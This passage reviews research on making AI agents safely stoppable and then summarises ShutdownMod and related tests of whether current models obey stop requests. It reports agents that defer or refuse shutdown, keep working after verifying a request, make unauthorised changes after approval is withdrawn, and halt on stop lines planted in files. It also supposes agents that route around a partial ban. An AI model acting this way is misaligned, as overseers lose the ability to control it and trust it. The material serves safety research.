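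Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to keep the interruption out of the task that the agent is learning. When someone presses the button, the agent's program temporarily replaces its usual policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, with a substitute:

probability of action a = θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

π(a) is the probability that the usual policy gives to action a, and π_INT(a) is the probability under the substitute policy. I is normally 1 when the circumstances call for an interruption and 0 when they don't. θ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how reliably the interruption takes effect. Suppose the usual policy would place a wrong order half the time and the substitute never would. If I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the chance of a wrong order is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, so leakage is 10%. If θ is 1, leakage is zero.

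Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility for any substitute policy, not only for standing still. They suggest interrupting a robot to make it step back from a cliff or do a different job for a while. For the pharmacy, the substitute could be "keep checking the refrigerators and sending alerts, but place no orders". The scheme then works as a selective off-switch, and the definition still covers it. The designers also choose which signals trigger the interruption, so they could require a digitally signed message.

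Whether interruptions distort what the agent learns depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: target = reward + γ × the highest estimate for any action available next
- Sarsa: target = reward + γ × the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next

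The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has just stepped outside, which earns no reward. Its estimated values are 10 for carrying a box and 2 for going back in. Under Q-learning, the target for stepping outside is 0.9 × 10, or 9, whether or not someone then interrupts. Under Sarsa, the target is 9 in dry weather but 1.8 when it rains and someone forces the robot back in. If it rains half the time, the Sarsa estimate averages about 5.4. A robot that values sorting boxes at 6 will keep going out if it uses Q-learning and stay in if it uses Sarsa.

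Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which the update after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's usual policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which studies several agents learning together, also describes learning rules like Q-learning as good candidates for safe interruptibility, because they can learn about one policy while the agent follows another.

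An interruption that always worked could prevent the agent from ever learning the value of ordering. In the proofs, θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it. Under one schedule that satisfies the proofs, the chance of failure is 1/√n after n visits to a situation, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. That failure rate might be acceptable for boxes but not for medicines. An agent that has finished learning doesn't need interruptions to fail sometimes, so a pharmacy whose model has fixed weights could set θ to 1 from the start.

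Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and show how to make it safely interruptible. A highly capable agent therefore doesn't have to resist interruption. But they leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This gap is serious because developers usually use such methods to train language models by reinforcement learning.

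The scheme also doesn't handle planned interruptions well. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. If the pharmacy barred orders every night at 2 a.m., the agent would have no reason to finish changing insulin suppliers before then.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that already understands what its shutdown button does. They give it two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. U_N scores the agent's normal work, and U_S scores how well it shuts down after someone presses the button.

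Simply switching from one score to the other gives the agent a reason to interfere. If it expects 100 points from normal work and 10 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 500, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction, f:

- If nobody presses the button, the score is U_N.
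- If somebody presses it, the score is U_S + f.
- f = expected U_N without a press − expected U_S after a press.

If the agent expects 100 points for work and 10 for shutting down, f is 90. The agent then expects 100 points whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up even one point of normal work to influence the button. Once somebody has pressed it, f is fixed, and the agent can raise its score only by doing well on U_S, which means shutting down.

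The same arithmetic applies if U_S rewards a partial shutdown instead of a complete one. The pharmacy could use a U_S that rewards sending alerts and placing no orders, which should make the agent indifferent to a "no orders" button. Such a U_S may be difficult to write, though. Soares and colleagues note that even a full shutdown is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would require parts of the agent to stay active for days.

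The method also has two known failures, and both would affect a partial stop. First, the agent won't make any effort to ensure that what it builds can be stopped. Suppose it writes a script that places routine orders, and making the script stop when the button is pressed would lose the agent 0.01 points of normal work. If the script keeps running after a press, U_S falls by 1,000 points, but f rises by 1,000 to compensate. The agent therefore keeps its 0.01 points and leaves the script unstoppable.

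Second, the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from watching the coin. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction depends on what the agent expects when nobody presses the button, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 points. A pharmacy agent of this design might arrange that, whenever a delivery was going badly, the pharmacist would bar it from ordering.

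In the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick points out another weakness. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts as if nobody can press it, so its safety depends on a vigilant person checking what it does. Soares and colleagues themselves concluded that no solution yet met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes an agent that is unsure what people want and can learn from whether they switch it off. The agent can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

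Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10 to the person, and being off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth −2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting leads to 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3. Waiting for such a person is never worse than acting, because it removes only the bad outcomes.

Waiting gains the agent nothing if it is certain what the action is worth, and becomes a loss if the person sometimes makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very uncertain agent, on the other hand, defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent never disables the switch when the person is fully rational, but that when the person is less than fully rational, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore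 warns against building agents on machine learning models that don't represent their own uncertainty.

People can also look less rational than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different days. An agent that treats this inconsistency as poor judgment has less reason to defer to that person. A pharmacist who approves an agent's orders should therefore be able to answer "I can't tell".

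Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty is enough. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain about the facts and not about the goal its programmers gave it. This is a strong objection to relying on the off-switch game alone, because the game assumes the agent is trying to serve the preferences the person acts on.

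### A worked example with a selective switch

The off-switch game includes only a full stop. The following example adds a selective stop. It doesn't come from any of these papers, and its numbers are invented.

The pharmacy agent's refrigerator alerts are safe and worth 4 a night. Its orders are risky, worth 6 if they are right and −10 if they are wrong, with equal chances. The pharmacist can tell whether the orders are right, and uses the switch only when they are wrong.

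| Switch | Value if orders are right | Value if orders are wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Full stop | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Perfect selective switch | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Selective switch with some collateral loss and leakage | 10 | 2 | 6 |

In the last row, the switch costs the pharmacy a quarter of the value of its alerts, and a tenth of the harm continues. In general, let c be the collateral loss, measured in the same units as the table, and l the leakage. When the orders are wrong, the selective switch beats a full stop only if

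4 − c − 10l > 0

If the switch doesn't affect the alerts, leakage has to stay below 40%. If it removes a quarter of their value, so that c is 1, the limit is 30%. The limit falls as the harm grows. If the harm from wrong orders were 100 instead of 10, even a switch that didn't affect the alerts would need leakage below 4%. Otherwise, the pharmacist should turn the whole agent off.

Now suppose the pharmacist sometimes makes mistakes, and the agent shares the pharmacist's values but can't tell good orders from bad ones. On its own, the agent would do best to send alerts and place no orders, which is worth 4. If the pharmacist makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the orders are good or bad, deferring to the pharmacist is worth 5 − 8e on average with a full stop and 7 − 8e with a perfect selective switch. Deferring is therefore worth more than 4 if the error rate is below 12.5%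 with a full stop or below 37.5% with the selective switch, so the selective switch gives the agent reason to defer to a less reliable pharmacist.

Suppose instead that the agent has a flawed goal, and its score counts every order as 6, right or wrong. It expects 10 points without a switch, 5 with a full stop and 7 with a selective one. Disabling the switch would therefore gain it 5 points if the stop is full and 3 if it is selective. If disabling either switch took effort worth 4 points, the agent would disable only the full stop. A selective switch gives this agent less reason to resist, but doesn't remove the reason.

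### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Under conditions that seem mild, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. Thornley also proves that more patient agents, which care more about later results, will sacrifice more now to influence the button later. This is awkward because patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

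Thornley proposes creating agents that lack such preferences. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters in one run. It could prefer a 100-step run with ten correct orders to a 100-step run with five. But it would have no preference between a 100-step run and one that a shutdown ended after 50 steps, so it wouldn't give up anything to avoid the shutdown.

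Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins on a small grid. Pressing a button on the grid made the run longer. The researchers wanted the agents to choose randomly among the possible lengths, and they measured this with a formula they called Neutrality:

Neutrality = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each length, and Σ means adding up the results for all lengths. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

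A partial stop can leave the length of the run unchanged. The pharmacy's agent might run for 100 steps with or without its supplier account. Thornley's condition lets the agent prefer the run with the account, and that preference would give it a reason to prevent the cancellation. This is an inference from the definition, and neither Thornley nor Thorstad reports it. If it is correct, an agent could accept every shutdown and still resist losing its account.

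One possible repair is to let the agent have preferences only between runs in which it also has the same abilities at each step. The agent would then have no preference about whether the pharmacist cancels the account. But it would also have no reason to renew an expiring password, even when everyone wanted it to keep ordering.

This would make a neutral agent give up even more value, and Thorstad already thinks it gives up too much. Suppose a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 20. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, whereas a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 11 coins. The gap grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. If the agent also had to be neutral about three tools that its actions could turn on or off, it would face eight combinations, and choosing evenly among them would leave each tool off half the time.

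Thorstad's objection is strongest when the agent's own choices determine how long it runs. A pharmacy would lose much less if it renewed the passwords and set the working hours itself.

### Agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal. People would put barriers in the way and remove them once the agent had done useful work. The barriers could also serve as tripwires. If developers feared that an agent might learn to hack, they could lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a hacker could open. An agent that learned to hack would open the safe and turn itself off.

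Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea with two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. The agent's second goal is useful work, which it pursues if it can't reach the button.

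The button has to turn the agent off completely. Otherwise, Conitzer warns, the agent might gather resources to make sure it had really pressed the button, or to press it many more times. The idea therefore doesn't carry over to partial stops. An agent whose goal was to lose its ordering ability would still be running afterwards, and it might lock the pharmacist out of the supplier's website to make sure nobody restored the account.

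A partial stop could even be worse for a shutdown-seeking agent than no stop. Suppose the pharmacy has promised to turn its agent off after 1,000 correct orders. Cancelling the supplier account leaves the agent running but unable to complete those orders, so it has reason to resist the cancellation, even though a full stop would achieve its goal.

Goldstein and Robinson use a similar dislike to deter a shutdown-seeking agent from misbehaving to get itself turned off. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer do anything to hasten its shutdown. This deters the agent only because it would rather avoid a slow shutdown. A slow shutdown also wouldn't protect a useful function, since an agent with so little computing power probably couldn't keep sending refrigerator alerts.

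Conitzer also worries that people may come to depend on an agent that one day manages to press its shutdown button. The pharmacy would then lose its alerts even though no one had decided to stop them. Any baseline function of a shutdown-seeking agent therefore needs a separate backup, such as an ordinary thermometer alarm.

### Putting obedience first

If obeying a stop is just one item in an agent's score, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh it. An agent that gets 50 points for obeying and 60 for placing one more order will place the order. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of task value can make up for disobeying it. Dictionaries order words in a similar way, putting a word that begins with "a" before one that begins with "b", whatever letters follow.

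The same ranking could put "place no orders" above every reward for ordering. But Benavoli and colleagues caution that an agent trained on examples of people's choices would find it hard to learn that a preference for shutdown depends on whether someone has asked for it.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent adds them up, with weights far enough apart that the lower scores can't outweigh the first.

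For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the agent's total by 2 × 73, or 146 points. The agent could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20, or 145 points, from the truthfulness, caution and task scores together, so it waits for approval whatever the task is worth within that range.

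In Nayebi's model, the person can answer only ON or OFF, and OFF shuts the agent down permanently. The model has no partial stop, but it could probably include one. The first score rewards the agent for waiting, whatever the answer is, so adding the reply "not this order, but carry on" shouldn't weaken that reward.

The second score protects only the full off-switch, so an agent could leave that switch alone and still find a way around a ban on orders. The pharmacy would have to add a score for each selective switch it wanted to protect.

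Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break these rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Developers would still have to train a model to follow the five scores, so Nayebi doesn't offer the design as a ready-made solution for current language models. Even then, if the agent waits for approval before every action, a person has to approve each one. The pharmacy could get much of the same protection from a harness that holds each order until someone approves it, without changing the agent's goals.

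### Would an ordinary agent resist?

These designs matter most if agents would otherwise resist being stopped, and Thorstad argues that nobody has shown this to be likely. Staying on helps an agent achieve many goals, but the agent may also have goals that count against resisting, such as respecting what people want.

Thorstad's reply to Thornley begins with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it until its owner says to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop changes the agent's situation because the agent can value obeying it, and because it is evidence that carrying on could do serious harm.

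Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by Krakovna and Kramar for assuming that training doesn't constrain what an agent wants in situations it hasn't met. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal a garden snake might still steal an albino one. Current models generalise much better than this, so the criticism seems right. Thorstad considers the tests in which current agents resisted shutdown too limited to show that agents would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

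A request for a partial stop could be better evidence for the agent than a request to shut down. "Stop ordering" indicates that something is wrong with the orders, whereas "shut down" might only mean that the server needs maintenance.

However, Thorstad's argument is weaker for the everyday errors that a partial stop would usually address. Thorstad is writing about existential catastrophe, where even a small increase in the chance of disaster should outweigh almost any task. A wrong box of insulin is a much smaller harm, so an agent confident in its stock count might reasonably conclude that the pharmacist has made a mistake, as an agent with no uncertainty does in the off-switch game.

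Thorstad also recommends making requests clear and explaining the reasons for them. This takes almost no effort for a partial stop. The pharmacist could write, "Stop ordering, because last night's insulin was the wrong strength, but keep sending the refrigerator alerts."

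## ShutdownMod: whether current agents obey a request to stop

AI agents usually, but not always, stop when told to. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents kept working, or tried to postpone or refuse the shutdown, in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting. Most models did worse when they had no way to check who had sent the request. Some also wrongly stopped because of a sentence in a file they were reading. All of these tests involved a full shutdown, and there is much less evidence about partial ones.

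### How the test works

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. (The colleagues include Elliott Thornley, who proposed agents with preferences only between runs of equal length.) They cut each recording short, added a request to stop, and gave the result to a model as its conversation so far. For example, a test might keep the first 20 of 40 messages in which an agent hunts for a bug, add "Stop now, please" and record what the model does next.

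The researchers took 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. They gave each of the seven models each of six requests at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests (7 × 150 × 6 × 10).

One request was a plain order to stop. The others gave a reason:

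- a human overseer wanted an emergency halt
- a system failure elsewhere needed the resources
- a scheduler had issued a shutdown signal
- the team had cancelled the task
- the agent had used 95% of its token budget, its allowance of text

The model could answer TERMINATE, DEFER or REJECT, or use VALIDATE to have the request's digital signature checked. For each request, the program running the test creates a private key, which can sign messages, and a matching public key, which can only check signatures. It signs the request's wording, the task's identifier and the time together, so nobody could reuse the signature to stop a different task. The model's instructions include a short code calculated from the operator's public key. If the signature is valid, the program replies "VERIFIED" and repeats the code. Checking is optional, so the model can stop immediately.

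### How often agents carried on

Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or issued more commands for its task. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, followed there by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 8.5% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 3.9%. In every setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 1.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3%.

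The wording of the request strongly affected whether some models complied. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 27.5% of the requests that mentioned a system failure but only 2.3% of those that said the task was cancelled. On SWE-chat, it disobeyed 18.2% of the plain orders, though some of this looks like confusion about the commands. In almost half of the non-compliant replies to that order, nearly all of them from Qwen, the model agreed to stop and then chose DEFER, which would leave the agent running. A clearer name for the command might fix this.

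These rates leave out replies in which the agent neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or badly formatted ones. On Terminal-Bench, such replies made up 6.0% of the total, so only 90.3% of all replies were stops. For DeepSeek, only 71.5% were. A harness waiting for a correctly formatted TERMINATE would not have stopped the agent after a garbled reply, even though such a reply isn't resistance.

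### Verified, but still running

Most agents that confirmed a request was genuine then stopped. The published figures imply that the models disobeyed about 1.1% of verified requests on SWE-chat, 0.3% on SWE-bench and 0.9% on Terminal-Bench. These cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench.

On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 1.8% of the requests it had verified and 28.7% of the rest. Verifying may not have caused the difference, because Qwen chose when to verify and may have done so mainly when it was already likely to stop.

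Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the agents' explanations for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation, at 38.6%, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few came after the model had used the signature check, which could have shown whether the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, the most common explanation, at 25.8%, was that the task took priority. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of non-compliant replies gave no reason.

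Other agents delayed shutdown to finish their task. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". It treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a recording to 1.2% in the last, which is consistent with agents delaying shutdown to finish, but on Terminal-Bench it was lowest at the end.

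The theory of shutdown resistance predicts that an agent with a goal will put its task first. But a model's explanation may not match what caused its behaviour, and a model trained to complete tasks might continue out of something like habit.

### Removing the signature check

Biyani and colleagues also sent the six requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature to check. On Terminal-Bench, the reported non-compliance rose from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. Part of the increase comes from a change in counting, because replies that ignored the request counted as non-compliant only in the plain-text runs. The first two columns of figures below instead give the share of replies that failed to stop for any reason.

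| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Didn't stop, with check | Didn't stop, without check | Didn't stop for the overseer's request, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
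| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |

On this measure, Fable 5's failures still nearly quadrupled without the check. About half of the failures without it came after the budget warning, which Fable 5 disobeyed 70% of the time. DeepSeek, however, stopped far more reliably without the check. With the check, it neither stopped nor did any work in a fifth of its replies, so the more complicated procedure may have given it more ways to fail.

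Removing the check also removed a line that called the request a "signed operator directive". GPT-5.6-Sol verified only 6.9% of the Terminal-Bench requests, yet stopped 99.7% of the time. The label may therefore matter more than the signature for some models. That would be a weakness, because an attacker can copy the label.

### Stop requests planted in data

In a further test, Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's request to stop in material the agent read during its task, such as spreadsheets, program code and database results. The agent was supposed to carry on. Gemini stopped on 26 of 32 planted requests, and Qwen on none.

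Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that can't check a request's source face a trade-off between ignoring genuine requests and obeying planted ones. The averages partly support this, since Gemini, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok were among the most reliable at stopping and were also the easiest to fool. But the averages for stopping cover six requests, while the planted tests used only the overseer's, which agents obeyed most readily. On that request alone, the trade-off looks much weaker. Fable 5 obeyed 96% of the genuine requests and only one of the planted ones, while Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed all the genuine ones and five planted ones. The samples are small, at about 50 genuine and 32 planted requests per model, but they suggest that a model can do fairly well at both.

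It is still unknown whether a signature check prevents false stops. The planted tests didn't include one, and in the main tests every completed check confirmed the request, so no agent had to handle a failed signature.

An agent can ignore a genuine request, like an ICD that keeps shocking under a magnet, or obey a line in a spreadsheet, like an ICD suspended by a bra clip. Making an ICD's sensor more sensitive would reduce the first error but increase the second, because it would detect more phones as well as more of the magnets that are badly placed. An agent can use both a message's content and its location, so reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other.

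A false stop can also do more damage to an agent. A stray magnet must be close to the patient and normally suspends only one function, but a planted sentence can arrive by email from anywhere and stop everything the agent does until somebody restarts it. At the pharmacy, that would include the refrigerator alerts. The pharmacy could let any staff member stop the orders but require a signature to stop the alerts, because stopping the alerts by mistake is more dangerous.

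Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, uses a related rule in a simulated test of agents. The agent should obey a weakly authenticated order to stop, but never a weakly authenticated message that gives it more authority. This rule is cautious, but it lets an attacker block useful work. Abouzahra acknowledges this drawback but doesn't measure it.

### From recordings to live agents

ShutdownMod blocks the commands that models issue, and a reply of TERMINATE doesn't show that a real process would have ended. The models also had no chance to prevent anyone from sending the request, so an agent that would have prevented it could still get a perfect score. All the tasks involved software, and the only goals tested were those in the agent's instructions.

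The models may also have recognised they were in a test. Two other AI models rated how much each conversation looked like a test, from 0 to 1. Terminal-Bench averaged 0.975 and SWE-bench 0.948, but SWE-chat averaged 0.788, close to the 0.807 that the same judges gave to a set of real conversations. That makes SWE-chat the most realistic of the three, though the ratings don't measure what the tested models noticed.

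Other researchers have found shutdown resistance in some models, often using a few specially designed scenarios. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) interrupted live agents, mostly running older models, while they checked the health of a server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. The two OpenAI models never mentioned the request to stop when it appeared in the output of a command. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they always mentioned it but still finished the job.

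In a separate test of six models, Munirathinam had the harness end the run as soon as a stop request appeared in a tool's output. This worked 120 times out of 120, as expected, since it didn't depend on the model's response. When the agents were only asked to stop, they did so 28 times out of 120. But this harness doesn't check for a signature, so anyone able to put the right line in a file could stop the agent every time. A harness that verified the signature first would act on genuine requests and ignore forged ones without relying on the model's judgment.

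### Asking an agent to give up one kind of action

No published experiment seems to have barred a leading model from one kind of action and measured both whether it obeyed and how well it did its other work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had users revise their requests partway through a task, which changed the agent's goal but not what it was allowed to do. Munirathinam tested a request to slow down and found no measurable effect, but the job often took only one command, so there was little to slow.

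The closest test is in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). While an agent prepared a change, for example to a record or a web page, the researcher withdrew approval for the change or altered another condition that the approval depended on. Without notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead with an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, the totals fell to 1 and 0. In 22 of the 36 cases without notice, the agent had no way to find out what had happened.

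Giving agents a tool to look up their current permissions worked less consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the permissions changed in 34 runs and made only 2 unauthorised changes, but Sonnet used it in 12 runs and made 22. Anyone who withdraws a permission should therefore tell the agent and have the service refuse the action, in case the agent has already sent the request.

In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents fixed a bug and then published the corrected program. When they could see that they had lost approval to publish to the live system, all 12 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet published instead to a staging system, which they still had permission to use. This partial stop was successful but easy. The agents didn't have to work out what was still allowed, because their instructions had told them to use staging if they lost approval for the live system.

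Abouzahra's simulation tests that judgment more directly. The model is given a list of planned actions and the conditions each depends on. When a condition fails, the model should suspend only the actions that depend on it. Three small open models suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have, a leakage rate of at least 94%.

Further training helped one of these models but also caused a new error. *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) reports that the trained versions suspended 46% to 86% of the actions they should have. But one version also suspended 26 of 34 actions (76%) that a second condition still allowed. Versions whose training included such backup conditions made this mistake at most once. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the rates are weak evidence of what a model like Fable 5 would do. But they show why a test of partial stops has to count the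 permitted actions an agent gives up as well as the forbidden ones it continues.

Researchers could adapt ShutdownMod for such a test by inserting a request like "place no more orders, but keep sending the refrigerator alerts". They would then have to let the agent keep working in a simulated pharmacy and count the alerts it missed and the orders it sent by any route. Checking only its first reply wouldn't be enough, because an agent could agree to the request and still email an order to the supplier's sales desk 20 steps later.
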